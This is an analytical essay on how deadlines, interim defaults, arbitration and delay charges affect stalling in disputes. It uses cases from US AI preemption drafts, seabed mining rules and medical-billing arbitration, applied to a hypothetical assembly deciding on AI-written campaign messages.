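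Expiry had the opposite effect on the Equal Rights Amendment to the United States Constitution. Congress sent it to the states in 1972 and gave them seven years to ratify it. It needed 38 states, and 35 had ratified it by 1977. Opponents in the remaining states did not have to win a vote, because a legislature that never took up the amendment blocked it as much as one that voted it down. Congress extended the deadline to June 1982, but no other state ratified by then. Three more did so decades later, and supporters still dispute whether the deadline was binding.

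A forced vote prevents either side from winning by inaction. Under the trade law in force in 2008, Congress had to vote on a trade agreement within 90 session days of receiving it and could not amend it. President George W. Bush submitted an agreement with Colombia that April. Two days later the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the timetable, and Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011. The House could do this because the timetable was part of its own rules. For the same reason, the campaign-messages assembly would need someone else to enforce its deadline.

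The last possibility is to transfer the decision, as parties do when they agree to arbitration after failed talks. In 2021 a Virginia commission, balanced between the two main parties, missed its deadlines for drawing new electoral districts. The task passed to the state's supreme court, which appointed two experts and approved their maps in December. If one side expects a better result from the new decision-maker, it has a reason to wait for the transfer. Some Democrats had worried about this in advance because Republican-controlled legislatures had chosen most of the judges.

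### The Seabed Authority's two-year rule

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Under a 1994 agreement, a member state whose nationals intend to apply for a mining licence can ask the Authority to finish its mining regulations within two years. If the Authority misses the deadline and an application is pending, its Council must "consider and provisionally approve" the application without the finished regulations.

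Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked the rule in 2021. In theory, this greatly helped Nauru. Governments that opposed mining had been able to prevent it by never finishing the regulations. Now they had to agree on strict regulations by July 2023 or risk an application with no detailed regulations in place. The voting rules also favour an applicant. If the Authority's expert commission recommends approval, the Council can normally reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority, and the approval takes effect if the Council does nothing for 60 days.

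The deadline passed without regulations or an approved mine. Many governments argued that a duty to "consider" an application left them free to turn it down. Nauru's partner had not yet applied, so nobody tested this argument. In July 2023 the Council declared that commercial mining should not begin before it had adopted regulations, which it aimed to do in 2025. That year The Metals Company instead sought a permit from the United States, which is not a member of the Authority. The Council ended its July 2025 meetings without adopting the regulations.

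The rule therefore helped Nauru in the bargaining by bringing it more attention and a faster schedule of meetings, but it didn't produce the result it seemed to guarantee. The outcome set for a deadline's expiry gives a party little power if its opponents can dispute what that outcome means and the same body decides who is right.

### A three-year pause in state AI laws

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

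The two sides made opposite predictions about the effect on Congress. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that the expiry date would force Congress to stay engaged. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the ban a "generational mistake". He argued that state lawmakers had been a backstop while Congress stalled, and that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

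In 2025, Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years, partly to give itself time to write a national law (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation and Federalism*). Senator Marsha Blackburn replied that states should keep their powers until Congress had passed one (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). After the proposal failed, advocates said its defeat was increasing the pressure for federal rules (Axios, *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails*, 2025).

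Under the 2026 draft, states could have regulated AI development again after three years. A company that feared fifty different sets of rules would have had a strong reason to seek a permanent federal law before then. A group that preferred state rules could have blocked such a law and waited, much as opponents of the messages wait for refusal in the example. Both predictions may therefore be partly right. Companies would have had little reason to hurry in the first two years, while they were protected from state regulation, but good reason to hurry in the third, as expiry approached.

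This assumes that Congress would have let the ban on state AI laws expire. In 1998 Congress banned certain state and local taxes on the internet for three years, then renewed that ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. AI Frontiers rejects the comparison because the tax ban concerned a narrow question of taxation. That is a fair objection to using the tax ban as a model for AI policy, but it doesn't make the AI ban's expiry date any more reliable, because companies could have asked for a renewal instead of a federal AI law.

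The draft also drew opposition from both parties' supporters. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes the conservative Republican Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter", and two union leaders, who called the draft a giveaway to the industry. An industry group objected to the audits. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contained only part of the draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on a narrower range of subjects, including safety audits and incident reports. The summary gives no expiry date for this ban.

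None of this had reached a full House vote by mid-September, when Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills waiting after committee approval. A Senate draft that month would also have overridden state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But by December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that none of the three main bills, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill. Since the three-year ban never took effect, nobody knows whether its expiry date would have prompted Congress to act.

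Waiting seems to have hurt the side that wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* had argued that companies were desperate for a ban on state AI laws because politicians would grow more worried about AI over time. A party that expects its chances to worsen has a reason to hurry even if it can tolerate the interim default.

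### Time limits for regulators and developers

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in December 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to get approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues' account of the bill mentions no time limit for the regulator to decide. If there is none, leaving an application undecided has the same effect as refusing it, and a rival company or a cautious official could gain by prolonging the review.

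Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the government already does. In the summer of 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the government cleared a wider release in July, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could. When the default is refusal, the applicant has a strong reason to cooperate quickly.

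A time limit that ended in automatic approval would give a developer less reason to cooperate quickly. Suppose the regulator has 60 days and needs 50 to test a model. If the developer takes three weeks to hand over the model, the regulator has only 39 days left, and the model may come out before the tests are finished. The clock could start only when the regulator has everything it needs, but the regulator could then stop it by asking for more. Requiring the regulator to decide by a fixed date, with reasons that a court can review, avoids rewarding either side for silence, though it might also lead to hasty refusals.

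The July version of the FRONTIER Act put time limits on emergency orders against dangerous models. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The government could renew a final order only if it made a new finding that a catastrophe was imminent. Once an order expires, the model can be used again, so the government has to keep justifying the restriction. This suits a danger that developers can fix in weeks. If the danger persists, a developer can contest each new finding and hope that officials make a mistake or miss a deadline.

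In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a different kind of time limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He combined this with compulsory risk assessments and a government power to block risky training. A fixed wait leaves little to stall, since neither the developer nor an opponent can change its length by arguing. But the developer may go ahead when the wait ends, so the evaluators have to find any serious problem before then, and the developer gains if they are slow. Companies would also have a reason to improve their models in small steps, none of which counts as "much stronger".

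Legislation can take longer to have effect than the waits Amodei proposes. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, would let the government halt a model in an emergency almost immediately. Most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is six to nine times as long as each of Amodei's waits.

The European Union has postponed a deadline in its AI Act. Duties for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to begin in August 2026. The technical standards that companies were meant to follow were not ready, so in November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed that the standards were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the kind of system. The European Parliament and the member states instead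 made those two dates the fixed start dates.

Fixed dates were an improvement in one respect. Companies help write the standards, and under the Commission's version, slow drafting could have postponed their own duties. Companies did not necessarily slow the work deliberately, since agreeing on technical standards is slow even when everyone wants them. But a company that has seen one postponement may expect another and put off its preparations. If enough companies do this, lawmakers will again hear that nobody is ready.

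### Haste, and the choice of date

A deadline can also make decisions worse. The United States Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on applications for new drugs by target dates. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the two months before their target dates went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The agency disputed their data, and they corrected some of it but stood by the main finding. A drug is not approved automatically when the agency misses a target, so deadlines may lead people to hurry even when no default takes effect at expiry. The comparison is not conclusive, because difficult applications may both take longer to review and carry more hidden risks.

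For the assembly on campaign messages, a rigid deadline would rule out another month of study even when the public would gain far more from the study than it would lose from the delay. If the assembly can extend the deadline whenever it likes, the campaign that gains from the interim default will keep finding reasons to ask for more time. A compromise is to allow one extension of fixed length, for a question the assembly has named in advance. A campaign that wanted to stall would still ask for the extension, but could gain from it only once.

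The choice of date for the vote can matter more than any later stalling. Suppose again that messages are worth 300 in the month before polling day, and that permission applies until the assembly votes. If the vote comes at the start of that month, supporters expect 120. If it comes the day after the election, they get the full 300. Whoever schedules the vote can thus give supporters an extra 180 without postponing anything, so the campaigns have good reason to contest the date before hearings begin.

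## Neutral fallbacks and charges for delay

Besides setting a deadline, the companies could choose a *neutral fallback*, an interim default under which neither side gains enough from delay to want it. By the stalling condition, its value to supporters must be within *c* of 100*p*, which is between 20 and 60 a month with the usual figures.

As the earlier figures showed, neither a halfway rule nor inaction is always neutral. Similarly, Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a model trained to have no effect on how people vote would have to hold back good arguments, or even lie, whenever a user was about to change their mind.

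A rule can also look even-handed and still favour one side. For example, a rule that lets every campaign use the voter records it already has gives one campaign an advantage when only that campaign has useful records.

### Partial permission

The companies could permit messages within limits, for example by letting the systems write for a district but not for an individual voter. To set the limits, they need to know the assembly's likely verdict and how much each side values each version of the rule. The campaigns have reason to mislead them, since the data campaign may get looser limits if it insists that district leaflets are useless to it.

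Even honest answers must be put on a common scale. One method gives each side's worst option a value of 0 and its best a value of 1. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that the result depends on which options are included. Suppose refusal is worth 0 to the data campaign, the limits 50 and full permission 100, so that the limits are halfway up its scale. Someone then adds a proposal to give campaigns the users' chat histories, which is worth 200 to the data campaign. Now the limits are only a quarter of the way up, and full permission is halfway. A campaign can therefore move the midpoint by proposing something extreme. Counting only options that the assembly could realistically adopt would help, although the campaigns would also argue about which options are realistic.

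Some questions have no partial answer. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) gives the example of a divorcing couple who can divide most of their property but both want the same vase. Partial permission to publish a secret can't protect it either, since telling a few people may be enough to release it for good.

### When both sides like the compromise

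The stalling condition treats a certain 50 as equal to an even chance of 100 or nothing. Many people would prefer the certain 50. Suppose each side values an amount *x* at √*x*, and the assembly is equally likely to permit or refuse the messages. Under a halfway default, each side gets a value of

√50 ≈ 7.1

every month. From the verdict, each expects only

0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5.

Both sides therefore prefer to wait, although they agree on the odds. After spending 20 on delay, a side still has 30, which is worth about 5.5.

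No division of the 100 would prevent stalling, because at least one side must receive more than 45. That side would have more than 25 left after paying for delay, which is worth more than 5. The companies could prevent stalling by making the limits so awkward that each side gets only 40, or a rise in the cost of stalling to 25 could prevent it.

The support of both campaigns is not enough reason for the assembly to adopt the compromise, because it may not suit the voters who receive the messages. Voters may also want the question settled, while neither campaign has any reason to press for an answer.

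### Lotteries and alternation

To avoid a comfortable compromise, the companies could hold a public lottery each month with a 40% chance of permission and a 60% chance of refusal. Both sides would then face the same odds during the delay as under the verdict, so neither would gain by waiting, however much it disliked risk. The companies would need to estimate only *p*, not the value of every possible compromise.

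They would have to draw again after each postponement. If they drew only once and the draw favoured permission, supporters would get the full 100 a month and have their usual reason to stall.

One way to set the odds is random dictatorship, which picks a member of the assembly at random and applies that member's preferred rule. If 60 of the 100 members firmly oppose the messages, a majority vote will almost certainly forbid them, while a random member will permit them 40% of the time. Supporters would therefore gain by stalling, because the lottery gives them 40 a month and the vote would give them almost nothing.

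Random dictatorship can also miss a good compromise. Dharan, Guru and Sun (2023), in *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining*, review a proof that the method's expected social cost, the total distance between the outcome and each person's favourite, is at most twice the minimum. The social cost can come close to that limit. Suppose each of 100 people has a different favourite, one step from a common compromise and two steps from everyone else's favourite. The total distance is 100 steps for the compromise and 198 for a random person's favourite.

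The companies could instead alternate between permission and refusal on a published timetable. If they switched every month, supporters would ask for a postponement just before each permitted month and gain 100 − 40 − 20 = 40. Switching every few days would prevent this, because any long postponement would include days under both rules. But a campaign could write all its messages on the permitted days and send them throughout the month. If the companies stopped that, each side would get a steady share of the benefits, and both might again be comfortable enough to prolong the arrangement.

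Neither method works when a short period of activity is enough to settle the outcome. An activity permitted for just the week before polling day can affect the election, and one permitted day is enough to publish a database.

### An outcome that both sides dislike

The companies could stop all campaign work during the delay, not just after a deadline, so that both sides would want a decision. They would only need to make the interim worse for each side than what it expects from the verdict, and they could do this without knowing exactly what each side expects.

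Laboratory evidence suggests that such a threat encourages agreement. Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, had 48 pairs of students bargain over two dollars in each of 20 two-minute rounds. If a pair failed to agree, it got nothing in some rounds, while in others a computer acting as an arbitrator divided the money. The students reached agreement more often when failure would leave them with nothing. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, found much lower dispute rates when failure destroyed the whole sum than under arbitration.

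Politicians can let the threatened penalty take effect. The 2011 agreement to raise the United States debt limit set up a bipartisan committee to reduce the deficit. If the committee failed, automatic cuts of about 1.2 trillion dollars over ten years, known as the *sequester*, would follow. They would be split equally between defence, which Republicans especially wanted to protect, and other programmes, many of which Democrats valued. The committee gave up that November. Congress delayed the cuts by two months, and they began in March 2013.

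The sequester may have failed because each party expected the other to give way, or because each preferred the cuts to the concessions it would have had to make. A fallback that both sides dislike also harms people outside the dispute. If AI systems refused all campaign work, a local council candidate with a small campaign would lose help with leaflets because two large campaigns could not agree. A campaign that expected the refusal could also prepare its texts in advance, so that the refusal hurt its rival more.

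### Handing the decision to an arbitrator

An independent decider could set the interim rule or take over the whole question if the assembly fails to decide. As with any transfer at a deadline, this is neutral only if both sides expect roughly the same outcome from the decider as from the assembly.

American labour law has long used this kind of fallback. In *conventional arbitration*, the arbitrator may impose any settlement. Many experts feared that this would discourage bargaining, because if arbitrators tend to split the difference between the two sides' final positions, each side does better by making an extreme demand and conceding nothing. These experts also feared a "narcotic effect", in which negotiators who used arbitration once would come to depend on it.

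Stevens (1966), in *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?*, proposed *final-offer arbitration*, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer without changing it. An extreme offer is then likely to lose, so Stevens expected each side to try to make the more reasonable offer, until the two offers were close enough for the sides to settle by themselves.

Later theory predicted that the offers would remain well apart. Suppose the arbitrator picks the offer closer to what they think is fair, and each side currently wins half the time. A side that moderates its offer by one unit gets one unit less in the half of cases it already wins, but it wins slightly more often, and each extra win gains it the whole gap between the offers. As the gap narrows, each extra win gains less, until further moderation no longer improves the side's average result. In Dickinson's experiment,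 the arbitrator's idea of a fair settlement averaged 500, with a standard deviation of 60, so the theory predicted offers of 425 and 575.

The evidence from real negotiations is mixed. Bloom and Cavanagh (1987), in *Negotiator Behavior Under Arbitration*, compared salary cases in New Jersey from 1981 to 1984. On average, the union's position exceeded the employer's by 3.0 percentage points in conventional arbitration and by 1.7 in final-offer arbitration, so final offers were more moderate, as Stevens expected. But states with compulsory arbitration sent 15% to 30% of cases to arbitrators, and the rate did not differ notably between the two systems. Henry Farber and Max Bazerman, however, report much higher settlement rates under final-offer arbitration in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1987).

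New York's police and firefighters came to rely less on conventional arbitration over time. Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues (2009), in *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration*, found that arbitrators decided 31% of police contracts and 26% of firefighters' contracts in 1974–76, the first three years of compulsory arbitration, but only 9% and 7% in 1995–2007. The later figures rest on an estimate of how many contracts came up for negotiation each year, but a modest error in that estimate could not explain so large a fall. Some cities remained dependent on arbitration, including Buffalo, which needed an arbitrator for nearly every police and firefighter contract. The process also came to take much longer, so a low rate of arbitration does not show that stalling was rare.

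In most laboratory studies, final-offer arbitration has been no better than conventional arbitration at preventing disputes, and often worse. Ashenfelter and colleagues found at least as many disputes under it, and so did Dickinson, although some of Dickinson's tests showed no statistically significant difference. Dickinson suspected that optimism was the reason. In related experiments, participants who wanted a low number expected the arbitrator's average to be 466, while those who wanted a high number expected 524.

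The order of events seems to matter more than these studies allowed for. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) ran 1,530 negotiations with 204 students. One player in each pair knew whether their own case was strong, while the other knew only that a third of cases were strong. A dispute cost each player 75 cents.

| Procedure | Negotiations that ended in a dispute |
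|---|---|
| Conventional arbitration | 41% |
| Final offers, with talks before the offers | 56% |
| Final offers, with talks after the offers | 37% |

The difference between 41% and 37% could easily be chance, but the 56% stands out. Most earlier experiments had tested only the version with talks before the offers. If the campaigns had to use final-offer arbitration, it would therefore make sense to have them exchange offers first and then give them a week or two to settle.

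### How a lopsided arbitrator attracts disputes

Since 2022, the United States has used final-offer arbitration when insurers and out-of-network doctors or hospitals cannot agree on a medical bill. Hoadley and Watts (2026), in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*, report that the government expected about 22,000 disputes a year, but there were 2.6 million in 2025. Doctors and hospitals won about 85% of them. Their median winning award was 445% of the benchmark, the median rate insurers have agreed for the same care in their own networks. Insurers' first payments were typically about 90% of the benchmark.

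On a treatment with a benchmark of 1,000 dollars, a doctor can accept about 900 or go to arbitration with a good chance of winning several thousand. Insurers' figures suggest that only about 6% of eligible claims reach arbitration, so most doctors still settle. But those who do arbitrate have little reason to moderate their offers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis*, the median winning offer for surgery rose from about 3 times the benchmark in early 2023 to about 13 times in late 2024.

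Doctors' groups say the benchmark is too low. Hoadley and Watts estimate that doubling it would lower the system's total cost in 2025 only from about $16.5 billion to $14.2 billion.

The choice of arbitrator may be part of the problem. Doctors and hospitals get first choice of arbitration firm, and the firms are paid for each eligible dispute. In late 2025 one firm ruled for doctors and hospitals in 99.4% of cases and another in 54.5%, and the firms that favoured them most also received the most cases. Hoadley and Watts cannot see the firms' reasoning, so they cannot rule out that insurers submitted weaker cases to some firms.

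Labour arbitration often uses safer methods. An outside agency may supply a list with an odd number of names, and the two sides take turns striking names until one remains. Bloom and Cavanagh found that unions and employers both preferred arbitrators who seemed to have favoured their side before, so either side would have gained an advantage from being given the first choice. The campaigns could choose their panel the same way, but they would still need an interim rule for the weeks when the panel heard the case.

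### Charges that make delay expensive

The assembly could widen the neutral range by raising *c*, the cost of stalling, instead of changing what the AI systems do in the meantime. With *p* = 0.4, even full permission becomes neutral when *c* reaches 60.

A fixed fee works badly when the stakes vary. In the medical disputes, the loser of a single case pays the arbitrator between 425 and 800 dollars. Someone who wins 85% of the time therefore pays the arbitrator at most 0.15 × 800 = 120 dollars per case on average. That may discourage a dispute over a small bill but would hardly discourage one over major surgery. Each side also pays an administrative fee, which the government cut from 115 dollars to 15 in June 2026. For the campaigns, a fee that deters stalling in spring may be too small to deter it in the month before an election.

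The assembly could also limit repeated objections. Kapeller and Steinerberger show why this may be necessary even when the person who rules on them is perfectly fair. In their model, two people bargain according to a known formula, and either may first ask a court to settle a small item at random. Each ruling slightly changes the disagreement point. In one example, Nash's solution already gives the first person the most they could receive, so a ruling in their favour can't raise their share, but a ruling against them lowers it. The second person gains on average from every appeal, and so has reason to contest one small item after another. Appeals are free in the model, and even a small fee might stop them.

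The American medical system limits repeat disputes by making a party wait 90 days before bringing another one against the same insurer over similar care. Breaches of this rule were among the most common reasons for rejecting disputes in 2025, when arbitrators ruled 18% of disputes ineligible. Enforcing such a limit adds work, because someone has to check each case.

Compensation from the favoured side is the most precise charge. Suppose the systems permit the messages, and the data campaign pays its rival for each month of delay. A payment of 60 would leave supporters with 40 and opponents with 60, which is what each side expects from the verdict. Supporters would still stall if the payment were below 40, and opponents would stall to collect it if it were above 80.

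The payment could instead depend on the verdict. If the assembly forbids the messages, supporters repay 100 for every month they used them while it was deciding. If it permits them, they repay nothing. Supporters then expect to keep

100 − 0.6 × 100 = 40

from each month of delay, the same as from the verdict. This works for any value of *p*, so nobody has to estimate the assembly's intentions. In effect, money makes the verdict apply from the beginning. Courts use a similar idea when they require someone who wants a temporary injunction to promise or deposit money, in case it later turns out that they were not entitled to it.

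Repayment is also possible when the question has no halfway answer, but someone must put a price on the messages, and the data campaign must still have the money when the verdict arrives. Campaigns often close after an election, so the assembly would need a deposit in advance. Money also cannot undo a lost election, and a campaign that expects the messages to win it the election may be willing to pay for them.

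### Whether charges are unfair to honest objectors

Charges can deter people from asking for time to prepare useful evidence. Suppose the systems permit the messages, and opponents have found evidence that is worth 90 to their case but takes a month to prepare. Waiting would lose them 60 compared with the expected verdict and another 20 in costs, so they would still gain 10 by asking for the month. If a flat fee raised *c* to 60, just enough to stop supporters from stalling, opponents would lose 30 by asking and would not ask. The fee would fall on people already suffering under the interim default.

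Charging only the favoured side avoids this, though the assembly has to know which side that is. It should charge that side no matter who requests the delay. Otherwise, the data campaign could avoid the charge by asking a friendly charity to make the request.

The assembly could also return the money to anyone whose objection raised a real question. Suppose the data campaign must deposit 60, and the assembly returns it to an honest campaign 80% of the time but to a staller only 20%. The staller expects to lose 48, so its gain of 40 becomes a loss of 8. The honest campaign from the earlier example, which valued delay at 70 under permission, expects to lose only 12, so it still asks for the delay. These figures depend on how well the assembly can recognise a real question, but a mistake leads only to a lost deposit, and the systems go on treating both campaigns as before.

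A group with no money can't pay even a refundable deposit, so the assembly could scale deposits to income or waive the first one. In the American medical system, three large organisations accounted for over three-quarters of the resolved claims in 2025, while many small local practices seem not to use arbitration at all. Hoadley and Watts do not show that fees caused this, and large organisations have other advantages, such as staff who work only on arbitration. But a procedure that charges everyone the same amount is unlikely to correct the imbalance.

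### Whether equal approval could choose the default

Stray's definition of political neutrality seems to offer AI companies a direct way to find a fair default. When asked about a controversial topic, a system should give the answer with *maximum equal approval*. To find it, researchers show possible answers to people on each side and ask whether each answer fairly includes their view, among others. From the answers that the same percentage of each side approves, they choose the one with the highest percentage. They would choose an answer that 45% of each side approves over one that 70% of one side and 20% of the other approve.

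Stray proposed this for answers, where it has clear advantages. It does not require the two sides to agree with each other or with the answer, and it protects small groups because their approval counts as much as that of large ones. It would be a reasonable way to choose a system's answers to voters about the dispute over campaign messages while the assembly deliberates.

Choosing what the system does is harder, because a system asked to write a personalised message must either write it or refuse, whereas an answer can describe both positions. Researchers would have to ask a different question, such as whether people would accept a given rule until the verdict. The rule with the most equal approval might be a compromise so comfortable that both sides would stall to keep it. A complete stop to campaign work would give both sides a reason to hurry, but almost nobody on either side would approve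 of it. Asking people whether they approve of an interim default therefore doesn't measure its neutrality, which depends on whether they prefer it to the verdict they expect.

A survey could ask people whether they would rather have the assembly's decision next month or keep a given interim rule for another month. The companies could then look for a rule under which few people on either side prefer to wait. Ordinary supporters might answer honestly, but the campaigns, which can cause delay, would not if they knew how the companies would use the answers.

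Someone must also decide who the sides are. Stray suggests that a practical survey may have room for only three to five groups, and warns that an opponent could manipulate a system into overestimating how widely a position is held. In the messages dispute, counting the texting firms as a separate side from the data campaign would give supporters of permission two votes out of three.

### Who chooses the fallback

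Since a fallback can favour one side, both sides will want to choose it, or to choose the person who does. This happened in American health care. According to Georgetown CHIR's *The Substantial Costs Of The No Surprises Act Arbitration Process*, some state laws and early versions of the federal law set payments by a formula, often based on the insurer's usual rate. Doctors and hospitals objected to the formula, and some states and eventually the federal law used arbitration instead. Doctors and hospitals now win most of the arbitrations.

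The campaigns could fight over the fallback, then over who chooses it, and so on indefinitely, but each dispute usually matters less than the one before. If the verdict will govern for 24 months and the assembly needs three months to reach it, the fallback governs for only an eighth as long. The campaigns should therefore spend less on fighting over the fallback than over the verdict, and less still on who appoints the chooser. The exception is a dispute shortly before an election, when the fallback may govern the only months that matter.

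It helps to choose the fallback before anyone knows whom it will favour. Suppose the parties agree on a rule for all future disputes about AI in campaigns, and each is equally likely to be the favoured side. Under a one-sided default like full permission with *p* = 0.4, the favoured side gains 40 from each month of stalling and the other side loses 60. On average, each party expects

0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10

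a month. Both would be better off with a neutral fallback, because stalling only moves benefits from one to the other and wastes 20 in the process.

A party that expects to be the favoured side more than 60% of the time would still choose the one-sided default. A company that sells AI systems probably expects to benefit from permission in most disputes about their use, and its critics know this. Postponing the choice until nobody knows the details of the next dispute does not help much with such parties, because they already know which side they will be on, as New York's unions and public employers do.

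Choosing early also means choosing without knowing *p*. Nobody can set the right limits on campaign messages, or the right odds for a lottery, years before an assembly hears the evidence. The parties would do better to agree in advance on a method that does not need *p*, such as repayment that depends on the verdict. They could decide early who pays, who holds the deposits and who will set the price of a month's use, and leave the price until the dispute arises.
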